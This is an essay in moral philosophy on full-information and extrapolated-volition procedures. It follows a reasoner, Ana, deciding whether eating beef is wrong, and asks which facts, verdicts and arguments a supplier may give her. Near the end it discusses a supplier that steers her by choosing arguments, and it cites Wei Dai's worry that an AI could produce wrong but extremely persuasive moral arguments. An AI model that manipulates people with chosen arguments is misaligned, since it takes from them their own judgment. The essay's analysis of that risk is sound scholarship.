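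Piper sees a weakness in this dependence on existing concerns. Brandt argued that people who had gone through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. Piper objects that their choice depends mainly on how benevolent they already were, rather than on the psychotherapy.

How bad this is depends on the procedure's purpose. In a theory of Ana's own good, the answer can reasonably depend on what she cares about. But if the wrongness of eating beef doesn't depend on her, a procedure that returns "permissible" whenever the person lacks sympathy is a poor way to find out whether eating beef is wrong.

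### Desires that survive too easily, and desires that don't

Some desires would survive any amount of information because people acquired them so early. Brandt recognized this and accepted the consequence: "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett thinks this should have worried Brandt more. A compulsive eater may know exactly what he is doing to his health, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after losing his job, his family and his friends. If facts don't weaken their cravings, the cravings are rational by Brandt's definition.

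Ana's case could go the same way. Suppose her parents taught her when she was four that farm animals don't count, and the feeling remains after she has learned everything there is to know about cattle. The feeling would then count as tested and approved under the procedure. The warning sign is a desire that stays exactly as strong throughout the procedure, particularly if Ana wishes she could be rid of it.

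Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Desires that the procedure changes would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it doesn't affect would be non-rational. This would at least let a designer report the results more honestly. The designer could say that the procedure didn't affect Ana's indifference to cattle, without claiming that her indifference was rational.

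Sennett reports that Norman Daniels finds cognitive psychotherapy too weak because Brandt rules out drugs, expert therapy, and reward and punishment. Daniels suggests using stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. But someone would then have to decide which of Ana's desires were clearly mistaken before the procedure had examined them. If the designer already believes that indifference to cattle is a mistake, he will use the stronger techniques on it, and Ana will end up sharing his view.

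Brandt also worried about the opposite error. Nearly every liking begins with an accidental association, so people who kept reminding themselves of this might conceivably weaken almost all their likings. In a passage that Piper quotes, his examples include a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. A procedure that removed these would remove attachments that hardly anyone considers mistaken.

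Brandt's answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders *would actually* diminish it. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that this is no distinction, because "would" already refers to imagined circumstances. That seems too quick, since one can conceive of a steel ball shattering when it lands on a carpet, even though it wouldn't. Piper argues more convincingly that if Brandt had said a desire is irrational only when reminders *will* diminish it, he would have had to wait and see which desires faded, and could not have argued in advance that benevolence is rational.

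Brandt's answer protects affection for one's mother only if that affection would survive the reminders. If it wouldn't, he has to call it irrational.

### One fact in many forms

A supplier has to present a fact to Ana in some form, such as a sentence, a number, a photograph or a film, and the same fact may move her in one form but not in another. If it does, "what Ana would want if she knew the facts" may have no single answer. Velleman raises this difficulty for Brandt.

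Suppose that 2 calves in 100 die from infected burns. The supplier could truthfully tell Ana that 98 survive, tell her that 2 die, or show her a photograph of one of the dead calves. If she ends up against beef after seeing the photograph but untroubled after hearing the percentage, her answer depends on how the fact was presented. A designer can check for this by running the procedure several times, presenting the same facts in a different form each time.

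Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness helps us choose among the forms only if we have a standard for what is ideal. If the ideal form is the one with the greatest effect, the supplier should use whatever is most shocking. If it is the one that produces the right response, the designer must already know which response is right.

Sobel's aim of showing a person what an option would really be like is a better standard. It works well for pineapple, where a taste conveys what matters. It is less clear what the standard requires for beef. A film of one calf shows what burning is like, but Ana would also need to know how many calves go through it. The supplier could give her both the film and the number, but would have to decide how much time to spend on each. Presenting the facts in every possible form has the same problem, because there are many more ways to show an injured calf than an unharmed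 one.

### When vividness distorts

Vividness itself can also mislead, a concern Allan Gibbard raised in 1990. A detailed film of an appendectomy might turn Ana against the operation, even though the film contains no falsehood and she still believes the operation would save her life. The film makes one part of the truth so prominent that she has trouble acting on the rest.

Ana's revulsion at the film of the calves could be the same kind of reaction, or it could come from properly taking in, for the first time, something she had only known in words. She would find it hard to tell which by introspection. The designer could check by showing her equally graphic material on a question where the answer isn't in doubt. If surgical films turn her against life-saving operations, the designer should not put much weight on how films of farms change her views.

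Another response is to balance the presentation, so that Ana sees both the appendectomy and what happens when an appendix bursts. This requires a way to tell when two presentations are equally vivid. *Two kinds of imaginative vividness* attributes to Kind the view that philosophers understand vividness too poorly to rely on it. One of Kind's puzzles is that people respond more emotionally to fiction than to thought experiments. Greater vividness in fiction might explain this, but existing accounts of vividness don't show how.

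Repetition raises a similar doubt. Sennett points out that drugs and conditioning also change desires, so cognitive psychotherapy doesn't necessarily correct desires just because it changes them. The distinction is easier to draw for beliefs, because a drug that changes someone's beliefs does so by disrupting the normal process of forming them. Sennett sees no readily available argument that cognitive psychotherapy doesn't disrupt desires in the same way. If Ana no longer wants beef after watching the film five hundred times, she may have understood something, or she may just have come to associate beef with an unpleasant film.

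### The missing viewpoint

Full information is a problem even if every fact comes in a suitable form. People choose between whole ways of life. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) gives the examples of choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each choice would change what the person values, so to compare the options she must take account of tastes and loves that she would have only after choosing.

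In his review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains why Rosati thinks no one could make such a comparison. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either leaves the chooser's tastes much as they were. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of obtuseness is different, because each takes a particular sort of person to appreciate fully. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

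Rosati also argues that a person might have no reason to care what such an adviser wants. Informed Ana would need enough empathy to feel her friends' hurt in order to understand how Ana's bluntness affects them. If actual Ana lacks that empathy, she may be as unmoved by the advice as someone who hates chocolate would be to learn that a chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie.

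Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible. He also suggests a less demanding ideal, in which a person knows everything *she* is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full ideal against a related complaint, that it ties a person to her current motives when she may have ideals that conflict with them. He replies by counting those ideals among her motives.

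In 1994, Sobel reached a conclusion similar to Rosati's in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* by asking how the informed person could get her information. The writer gwern sets out the options in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument. Suppose, for example, that Ana wants to compare life as a rancher with life as a vegan cook.

She could read about both lives without living either. But living them may reveal things that no description could tell her.

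If she lives the two lives one after the other and remembers everything, she won't experience the second as it would really be. After being a rancher, she can't find out what it is like to be a cook who has never been near a slaughterhouse. If she is the cook first, she will then be a rancher who remembers years of refusing meat. The two orders may also leave her with different preferences.

She could forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end. Each experience would then be closer to actually living that life. But she may have judged ranching better as a rancher and cooking better as a cook. She would have to weigh those judgments, and there is no obvious reason to expect her to do that well when she suddenly remembers both lives.

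Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that full information removes limits that help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". Ana loves her family partly because it is the only family she has had. A version of her with memories of ten thousand families might not love any of them in that way.

gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the informed person must never make a mistake. Any moral system can err in some situation, so this standard would rule out all of them. If Ana is allowed to err, she can judge lives imperfectly, as people already do. gwern also cites Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what an experience is like is evaluative in any important sense and thinks that someone could judge a life without adopting its viewpoint.

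gwern's reply succeeds if the procedure is an instrument. An adviser who misjudges a few lives can still be useful, just as a watch that loses a minute a day is. But if informed Ana's preference *defines* what is good for her, there is nothing for her to be mistaken about. If she prefers cooking after one order of lives and ranching after the other, the definition gives two answers. It needs a rule for choosing between them, and no further fact about ranching or cooking will supply one.

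Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but, in gwern's summary, has more empirical worries. Learning enough could take lifetimes, and each new piece of information might reverse the previous judgment. Brandt's limit to the science of the person's day would reduce the amount to learn, but Loeb objects that it makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. If the scientists of Ana's day believed that cattle felt nothing, her taste for beef would pass the procedure, but the same taste might fail a century later. So a designer has to choose between an information condition that includes the errors of the time and one that may not produce a single viewpoint.

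### Daniels's two constraints

Daniels's main objection is that two of Brandt's requirements conflict. According to Sennett, these are the empiricist constraint, that justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone, and the disalienation constraint, that a moral code must appeal to the agent's actual or rational desires. Daniels also argues that the two constraints are inconsistent with any attempt to base morality on empirical facts.

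Ana's case suggests how they could diverge. Her parents and neighbors shaped her desires, partly by praising some things and condemning others. Brandt doesn't allow anyone to influence her that way during the treatment. But if her upbringing gave her a desire that no fact can remove, the disalienation constraint lets that desire help determine which moral code is justified for her. Which code is justified then depends on what her parents happened to praise, as well as on facts and logic.

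Brandt could say that Ana's having the desire is an empirical fact, so the procedure has used only facts and logic. That is true of what the supplier provides. But if the empiricist constraint was also meant to stop moral opinions from deciding the result merely because somebody holds them, it has failed, since her parents' opinions still affect the result. Changing the supply rule can't fix this, because Ana had absorbed those opinions before the supplier told her anything.

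### "Cruel", theorems and validity

Some statements are harder to classify than a report about hot irons or a bare verdict on beef.

"Cruel" is what philosophers call a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. If the description can be separated from the criticism, Ana loses little when the word is banned. The supplier can say that the farmer causes pain he could easily prevent, and Ana can add the criticism if she wants to.

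Some philosophers deny that the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" can be separated from the evaluative part. They think that nobody could pick out what the acts people call cruel have in common without some grasp of why cruelty is bad. Defining cruelty as causing avoidable pain would wrongly include a dentist, who could avoid causing pain by refusing to treat the patient. Defining it as causing unnecessary pain excludes her, but only because the reader has judged that healthy teeth are worth some pain. If these philosophers are right, "cruel" carries information that the supplier can't fully convey in non-evaluative words, and the ban withholds it. The ban is still the safer choice, because the supplier can describe what happened in as much detail as Ana wants.

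Theorems easily qualify as non-evaluative facts. For example, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a certain short list of conditions. The supplier can state the theorem and the conditions in symbols, and just has to avoid calling the conditions "fair". Learning the theorem may still change the moral opinions of someone who thought that a fair voting system had to satisfy all of them.

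"This argument is valid" also seems to pass, since an argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, and a logician can check this without any moral views. But this makes the rule easy to get around. The supplier could give Ana a numbered list of sentences and tell her that sentence 4 follows from sentences 1 to 3. If those are the premises and conclusion of the argument about beef, she now has the whole argument, and the supplier has asserted only a fact about logic. The supplier can't tell her that the argument is *sound*, because that would assert the moral premise. But she already gave that premise a credence of 0.8, so the effect on her may be the same.

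A statement can also convey a verdict simply by referring to it. "The last sentence in the blue notebook is true" contains no evaluative word. But if that sentence is "eating beef is wrong", and Ana can open the notebook, the supplier has told her that eating beef is wrong. So besides banning evaluative words, the rule must exclude any statement from which Ana could recover a verdict by looking something up.

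### Verdicts inside facts

"Most ethicists condemn eating beef" is a sociological claim. Suppose Ana thinks the probability that most ethicists condemn eating beef is 0.7 if it is wrong and 0.3 if it is permissible. When she learns that they do, her credence that it is wrong should rise from 0.3 to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.21) = 0.5, though she has learned nothing about cattle or the ethicists' reasons. "You would condemn it after reflection" is a psychological prediction, and the same calculation for a 95% reliable prediction raised her credence to 0.89.

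Both statements are verdicts stated as facts, and they bring back the problems of verdicts. The designer can detect such a verdict's influence by asking the reasoner why she changed her view. If her only grounds are that other people, or a later version of herself, hold the new view, she has deferred to them.

Brandt bans the influence of prestige, which should keep the idealized reasoner from deferring to ethicists, but his other rules allow her to be told what ethicists think. There is public evidence of their opinion, and it is relevant by his causal test because it would move her. So the supplier has to tell her what ethicists think and then somehow prevent this fact from affecting her in the usual way.

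A list of forbidden words would not help much to keep verdicts out. If "condemn" is on the list, the supplier can still suggest that ethics teachers condemn eating meat by reporting that most of them don't eat it.

A broader rule would exclude every fact about anyone's moral attitudes. The supplier could apply it without any view about beef, but Ana would lose facts she needs. If she refused the Sunday roast, her sister might be hurt because she considers refusal an insult. Ana's own tolerance of beef might come from loyalty to a family of ranchers, and to see this she has to learn about her own attitudes and theirs. On Railton's account, she is meant to be fully informed about herself.

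A more precise rule would allow facts about attitudes but block their use as evidence of what is right. In a simulation, the designer could run a second Ana who gives no weight to anyone's moral opinion as such. If the fact about the sister still influences this second Ana, that is because she cares about her sister's feelings. If the fact about the ethicists no longer influences her, the first Ana was deferring to them. The designer would keep effects that come from caring about people's feelings and discard those that come from deference.

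This test doesn't require a view about beef, so it avoids the circle. But it still relies on the designer's evaluative judgment that deference is an illegitimate way to form a moral opinion, and Sliwa and Enoch would disagree. It may also be hard to build. People discover their own biases partly by taking their friends' criticism seriously, and an Ana who couldn't do that might reason worse about everything.

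Choosing what to include is harder still if time is short. The supplier can't list every truth about a farm, such as the number of its fence posts. If it picks the truths that bear on whether eating beef is wrong, it needs an opinion about what makes eating beef wrong. Brandt's causal test avoids this by admitting whatever would change Ana's desires, but that also makes the gory details of surgery and the opinions of ethicists relevant. A designer who narrows the test to exclude them has to say which effects on Ana are the right kind. That requires a judgment about good reasoning, though not about whether eating beef is wrong.

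### Mistakes that no fact corrects

Ana may have every fact she needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose 20% of farms use anaesthetic when they burn the horn buds. Of those farms, 90% carry a welfare label, and so do 30% of the others. Ana knows all three figures. She sees the label on a package and concludes that the farm has a 90% chance of using anaesthetic. The correct figure is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%.

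Repeating the three figures more vividly would not help, since she hasn't forgotten them. The supplier could tell her that the answer is 43%, a non-evaluative fact. This would correct her belief about the package but not the habit that produced the mistake, so she would probably go wrong again with the next label.

Adding a rule of logic to the list of facts doesn't help either. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, and is happy to go on adding premises forever. Brandt's inclusion of the principles of logic faces the same difficulty, because Ana can believe all of them and fail to use them.

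When the mistake leads to a moral conclusion, the supplier can't even state the correction. Suppose Ana thinks it is wrong to buy a stolen bicycle because the money encourages the thief to steal another. She also knows that when she buys beef, her money pays the farm to raise and burn another calf, but she believes she has no part in what happens to the calves because she never touches them. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle needn't have touched its lock either, but Ana hasn't thought to compare the two cases. There may be a difference between them that would justify her, but more information about bicycles or calves is unlikely to make her look for it. She needs someone to point out that her reason for not buying the bicycle seems to apply to the beef as well, and that would be giving her an argument.

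## Supplying arguments

Ana had all the facts about the stolen bicycle and the butcher's beef but hadn't drawn an inference from them. A supplier that is allowed to give arguments can point out the inference, and she can then check it.

Suppose Ana objects to causing serious suffering for small pleasures. She once stopped speaking to a neighbor who kicked his dog to make his friends laugh. She has also seen the film of the calves, knows where her money goes, and would admit that beef makes dinner only slightly nicer than a good lentil stew does. She has never thought about all of this at once, so the supplier writes it out:

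1. It is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small pleasure.
2. By buying beef, Ana causes calves serious suffering.
3. What she gets from beef, beyond what other food would give her, is a small pleasure.
4. So it is wrong for her to buy beef.

Ana already believed lines 1 to 3, say with a credence of 0.9 in each, yet her credence in line 4 was 0.3. As with the earlier argument about beef, she can't consistently put line 4 below 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. Bayes' rule showed how far a verdict should move her, but it doesn't explain how she could learn from this argument, because it describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of her beliefs, and arguments are useful to people who haven't done so.

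She also doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the list. A verdict from an advisor that would say "wrong" regardless left her at 0.3, but if the same advisor gives her this argument, line 4 still follows from lines 1 to 3.

### Premises, steps and selection

An argument that someone else supplies has three parts, and Ana can't check all of them equally well.

The premises may be things Ana already believes, as they are here, or she may have to take them on someone's word. Foley (2009) points out in *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others* that when a person tells you something, you have to ask whether they are sincere and whether they are reliable. If Ana had never seen the film, line 2 would raise both questions about the supplier.

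She can check the steps herself by looking for a way that lines 1 to 3 could all be true while line 4 was false. If the argument is short, she will probably find any gap.

The remaining part is the choice to show her this argument and not another. Suppose the supplier also knew an argument about fireworks. Ana's town sets them off every summer, they terrify dozens of dogs, and she has always thought them harmless fun. If reminded of this, she might have realized that she doesn't believe line 1 without exceptions. If her credence in it fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the minimum for line 4 would fall from 0.73 to 0.49. But the four lines are the same whether the supplier searched for such cases and found none or found one and withheld it.

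Selection wouldn't matter if Ana were certain of the premises, because a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion whatever other arguments she hears. It matters a lot in ethics, where people are rarely certain of a general principle and often give it up when they hear a good counterexample. This doesn't establish how far a supplier could change her view by selection alone.

### When accepting an argument is deference

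Suppose a supplier gives Ana the argument "Whatever this supplier condemns is probably wrong, and it condemns eating beef, so eating beef is probably wrong." This has premises and a valid step, but if Ana accepts it, she defers as much as if she had heard only the conclusion. The deference could also be less obvious. The supplier might give her an argument against eating beef that includes the premise that a calf's pain matters as much as a child's. If she accepts this premise only because the supplier asserts it, she has deferred on the hardest moral question in the argument and reasoned for herself about the rest.

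By contrast, hardly anyone objects to taking line 2 on trust, because it concerns what happens to calves. So a designer who wants arguments to replace deference has to check which premises are moral and where Ana got them.

Accepting a long argument can also amount to relying on testimony. Suppose Ana judges each step correctly 99.5% of the time. The probability that she makes no mistake is about 0.985 for an argument of three steps, but only about 0.37 for one of 200 steps. If she still accepts the long argument with confidence, she must be relying on something besides her own check, most likely the supplier's reputation for care. Mathematicians are used to this. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colors are enough for any map required a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and most people who accept the theorem have checked none of them.

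The same explanation can be an argument to one person and a verdict to another. Hills discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism but isn't good at noticing them. When women he knows call someone sexist and explain why, he can sometimes see the sexism. At other times he can't see what they are pointing to, or sees it but can't see why it counts as evidence. Jones thinks he should have been willing to accept their judgment in those cases. She may well be right, but if he accepts it, he is deferring to them, even though they gave him reasons.

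To find out which of these is happening to Ana, a designer could run the procedure again with the same text and tell her that it comes from a source she distrusts. If she still changes her mind, she probably did so because of what she could check. If she stays at 0.3, she was relying on the supplier the first time. (She might also read a distrusted source unfairly, so the designer should try a few sources.)

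### Starting from her own motives

Many philosophers who object to moral deference are happy for people to influence one another with arguments. In a philosophy forum post, *Some counterarguments against pessimism’s view on moral testimony*, flight747 (2018) quotes Hopkins's summary of their position, that we should listen to others' arguments and think the matter through, but "not be swayed by authority".

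Allan Gibbard draws a similar distinction in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). A speaker has Socratic influence when she prompts a listener to think of something that he then accepts on his own. She claims authority when she expects him to accept it partly because she does. Socratic influence doesn't require questions, so the four lines about beef would be an example. However, Gibbard doesn't think anyone can reject authority altogether. Ana got most of her standards by believing her parents and neighbors, so if other people's word counted for nothing, she would have little reason to trust her own standards.

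*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) draws a related contrast for belief in general. It argues against Linda Zagzebski's thesis that when you learn what an authority believes, you should adopt the belief and let the authority's word replace all your earlier reasons. The paper finds this especially implausible when you and the authority already agreed, perhaps for the same reasons. It proposes a "Socratic account" instead, on which a good authority also gives you reasons that bear on the ones you already had. The argument about beef does this for Ana by making her anger at the neighbor a reason to change her dinner.

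Bernard Williams gives the best-known account of why such a change would be Ana's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to do moral theory without alienating people from their deepest values and projects. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to motives she already has. In later papers, he says there must be a "sound deliberative route" from those motives to the action.

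Williams counts not only desires as motives but also loyalties, emotional habits, ways of evaluating things and long-term projects. He also understands deliberation broadly. It includes finding the easiest means to an end, fitting two aims into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. A person can also gain or lose a desire by imagining an outcome more concretely, and Williams allows that "the persuasions of others" may encourage her to do so. So the result can still be Ana's even if a supplier spoke first.

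Persuasion doesn't always work this way, though. Williams takes an example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family's claim is false or confused, because Owen has no motive from which he could reason his way to enlisting. A moving speech might give him the desire to enlist and the belief that he had a reason to. But it wouldn't show that the family had been right, because he wouldn't have acquired that desire and belief by considering the matter correctly.

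Ana is better placed than Owen because she already hates to see suffering inflicted for fun. If she didn't, she would reject the first of the four lines however often the supplier repeated them. Williams accepts this consequence. He says we can call such a person cruel or selfish, but calling her irrational is "bluff".

### Conversion

McDowell (2012), in *Might there be external reasons?*, considers whether Williams is right to be skeptical of external reasons. He points out that on Williams's view, ethical reasons are reasons only for people who are, or can be brought to be, motivated by ethical considerations. He replies that people can come to see a reason without deliberating their way to it. A good upbringing teaches them to see some reasons without arguing for them. Someone who missed that upbringing may need something like a conversion, which changes his motives in a way that no reasoning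 from his old ones would have. He might then correctly see what he had been blind to.

In *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), Wang Huaping (2024) argues that conversion is a different psychological mechanism from deliberation, basing the argument on the distinction between a whole person and the processes within her. A convert's resulting beliefs about reasons can motivate him by themselves, and Wang thinks they can make him aware of facts about value that were there all along.

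If that is right, a procedure that supplies only arguments will miss some reasons, however good the arguments are. A version of Ana who felt nothing for animals might need to spend a winter looking after calves. But she can't check a conversion the way she can check an argument, because even if she listed the events of that winter, none would have to lead to the next.

A designer could count a conversion as an improvement if it meets the person's earlier standards. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact he simply hates Steve and has rationalized the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of what Fred really wants. The procedure changes Fred's feeling directly, without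 giving him an argument. But the change fits a belief he already held, so Williams could probably accept the result.

McDowell's convert may have had no earlier standard that favors the change. His later approval is weak evidence that the change was an improvement, because cult converts approve of their conversions too. His conversion would be an improvement if he now sees something real. That standard is coherent, though hard to apply, if the procedure is only an instrument for discovering what is right. But if the procedure defines what is right, the standard is circular in the same way as a rule of supplying true verdicts.

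Sometimes there is indirect evidence that experience has improved someone's perception. A person who has learned to hear jazz can tell two trumpeters apart on a recording, and anybody can look up who was playing. If Ana came back from her winter on the farm able to spot a sick calf before the vet did, that would suggest she had learned to perceive something and hadn't just grown fond of calves. But she could perceive calves better and still be wrong about what people owe them.

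Williams doesn't try to separate deliberation from conversion precisely. He says there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and that this vagueness is welcome in a theory of practical reasoning. It is less welcome to someone building the procedure, who must decide whether to include the winter on the farm.

### All arguments, her own, or the supplier's choice

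Besides defining what an argument is, a supply rule has to specify which arguments Ana gets. It could require the supplier to give her all of them, limit the supplier to those she would have found on her own with more time, or let the supplier choose.

Letting the supplier choose which arguments to give Ana takes the least time. A good teacher who noticed her mistake about the bicycle could correct it with a one-sentence comparison that she might not think of in a decade. But Ana can't check how the supplier chooses. This rule suits a designer who already trusts the supplier not to steer her, though such a designer could probably trust its verdicts too.

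If the supplier may give Ana only arguments that she would have found on her own with more time, her own thinking determines the selection. This resembles the part of Yudkowsky's proposal he calls "thought faster", which covers the man who finds a simpler way to reach his banana after another week of thought. But as with any long reflection, her loyalty to a family of ranchers could bias her throughout the extra time.

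Yudkowsky says that the extrapolation shouldn't produce the person you would become if you decided everything in a padded cell, because in real life people grow up among others and learn from them. Learning from others would help Ana, since a friend might mention the bicycle, but it also makes her arguments depend on which friends the simulation includes. Yudkowsky suggests that the extrapolation may leave out some social influences. For example, it needn't search for the most appealing trashy television show. Whoever decides what to leave out has some of the power that the second rule was supposed to take from the supplier.

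Yudkowsky says he uses "thought faster" to cover thinking *smarter* as well, including what a mind could do with more neurons. With more time, Ana would probably find arguments that she could follow today, but with a much larger brain she might find arguments that she couldn't follow at all today. It is a stretch to call those the arguments she would have found herself.

### How far from the present Ana

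Yudkowsky's notion of distance captures this difference. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the person as they are now. The argument about beef is at short distance, since Ana would agree as soon as she heard it. A conclusion that only the larger brain could follow is at long distance. Fred's wish not to murder Steve is at medium distance, because he would need to change before he could see it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would consider this distance short, like that of learning which box holds the diamond.

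Williams makes a related distinction about someone who doesn't know a fact that would move her to act. He thinks we can say that she has a reason to act only when the fact's relevance is fairly close and immediate. Otherwise we should say that she *would* have a reason if she knew the fact. Similarly, one could say that Ana already has a reason to give up beef if three obvious premises lead to that conclusion, but that if the argument takes a thousand pages, she merely would have a reason if she knew the argument.

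Yudkowsky gives distant conclusions less weight instead of setting a maximum distance. He reduces the weight of "do this" much faster with distance than the weight of "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

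Yudkowsky measures a wish by how much of the future it rules out, not by whether it is worded as a command or a prohibition. Almost any command can be reworded as a prohibition. For example, "breed as many cattle as you can" becomes "don't leave any cow unbred". Not destroying cheesecakes rules out very little, but not leaving any cow unbred rules out nearly everything else that people might do with their land, so that prohibition would need as much support as the original command.

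This caution is about acting on idealized Ana's conclusion, and it leaves open how far she should be allowed to reason. If she followed every step of a long argument, she wasn't deferring. But the actual Ana, who has to choose the dinner, can't follow the argument. She can only take its conclusion as a verdict from her idealized self, and either defer to it or ignore it.

### Order and stopping

Giving Ana all the arguments seems like the fairest rule, because nobody chooses which ones she hears. Arbital's entries on extrapolated volition describe the idealized person as having considered "all the arguments", and add that she should be able to assess whether the arguments are valid and reject the bad ones.

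She could never finish, though, because there are infinitely many arguments. Adding a harmless step to any argument makes a new one. Even if the rule covers only arguments of exactly 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10^300 possible strings. A computer that had checked a trillion strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30. Almost all the strings are nonsense, but something has to separate the arguments from the rest, and she would have to choose where to start.

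The order in which the reasoner hears arguments can determine what she concludes. Suppose she believes that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small pleasure, and that nothing most decent people do every day can be seriously wrong. If she hears the argument about suffering first, she concludes that eating beef is seriously wrong. When the supplier then reminds her that most decent people eat it, she treats eating beef as a counterexample to her belief about decent people. If she hears the argument about decent people first, she concludes that eating beef is at worst a minor wrong, and then treats it as a counterexample to her principle about suffering. She hears the same two arguments in both cases and makes no invalid inference in either.

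She could avoid this by waiting until she had heard both arguments before concluding anything. That works for two arguments, but on an endless list she would wait forever. So the designer also needs a rule for when to stop, and a natural one is to stop once she has gone a certain number of arguments without changing her mind. Suppose that Ana starts out thinking beef is fine and reverses her opinion at the 10th argument, the 100th, the 1,000th, the 10,000th and so on. Her opinion can then look settled at two points where she holds opposite views. A rule that stops after 500 arguments without a change ends at the 600th, when she thinks beef is fine, and a rule that waits for 5,000 ends at the 6,000th, when she thinks it is wrong.

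Arbital discusses a smaller case of the same kind, in which a man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help him is to work out what he would ask for if someone explained that his preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with the explanation, Arbital suggests falling back on something less ambitious, such as finding out which topping he would pick from all three or letting him choose for himself. Similarly, if Ana's opinion of beef depended on the order of the arguments, the designer could report that and let her decide what to eat.

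Alternatively, Ana could set the order of the arguments and the stopping point herself. Yudkowsky wants a person's volition extrapolated as she would wish it extrapolated, and the procedure would ask Fred whether he wants a given desire to count before it works out what he wants overall. Ana could likewise say how long she wants to reflect and whom she wants to hear from first. Her answer might change after she had heard a few arguments, so somebody still has to decide when to ask her. But a designer can make that decision without knowing whether it will favor beef, unlike a supplier that picks each argument after predicting its effect on her.

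## How far chosen facts and chosen arguments can move a reasoner

A supplier that can predict how each argument will affect Ana might find one that leads her to whatever conclusion it wants. In its most extreme form, the worry is that for any mind and any conclusion, some argument would bring that mind to that conclusion. If so, Ana's accepting a conclusion shows only that somebody wanted her to accept it and searched hard enough to find an argument that would persuade her.

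The worry is about arguments that convince, whether or not they are good. Validity alone does not make an argument convincing. Every conclusion has a valid argument, since every statement follows from itself, but "eating beef is wrong, therefore eating beef is wrong" would convince nobody to give up beef.

### Keys and locks

*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay by Yudkowsky, is compatible with all this, though it sounds like a denial of it. He argues that for every argument, however convincing people find it, some possible mind would not accept it. Suppose a mind runs on transistors, and one of them puts out +3 volts when the mind agrees with something. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with an extra part (in Yudkowsky's telling, a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor) that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment, and that mind would not agree.

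Each mind could still be convinced by some argument, even if no single argument would convince every mind.

But Yudkowsky's engineer could also build a machine that answers "beef is fine" whatever anyone tells it, and no argument would bring that machine to the opposite view. So the worry can only be about minds that respond to arguments, as idealized Ana must if there is to be any point in giving her arguments. Yudkowsky allows that certain sequences of arguments might compel any neurologically intact human, and says this is "hardly the same thing from a philosophical perspective." He is right that the two claims differ, but someone building a procedure around a human reasoner should worry about this possibility.

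Nobody has shown that humans can be led to every conclusion. But it would be nearly as damaging if a skilled supplier could usually lead Ana to either answer on a question where she has no firm opinion.

### Cranks and adversarial examples

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes being persuaded by one argument after another. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals, the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they couldn't all be right, since Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology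 professors.

He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. But he thinks that a skilled talker could argue the average uneducated person "into anything", and that such people are right to refuse any belief that sounds weird. He also sees a drawback to refusing, because although people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, only they can find out that something basic is wrong. An idealized Ana who protected herself by refusing weird-sounding beliefs would be useless, because the procedure would return the opinion she started with.

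Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, worries about much stronger arguers. He thinks even an AI sincerely trying to help people with moral questions might produce arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive. He compares these to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning system gets them wrong. An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still fail on pictures that someone has searched for. Human moral judgment may likewise be sensible only within a small range of familiar situations, and an AI that looks for whatever people find most convincing could unintentionally search outside that range.

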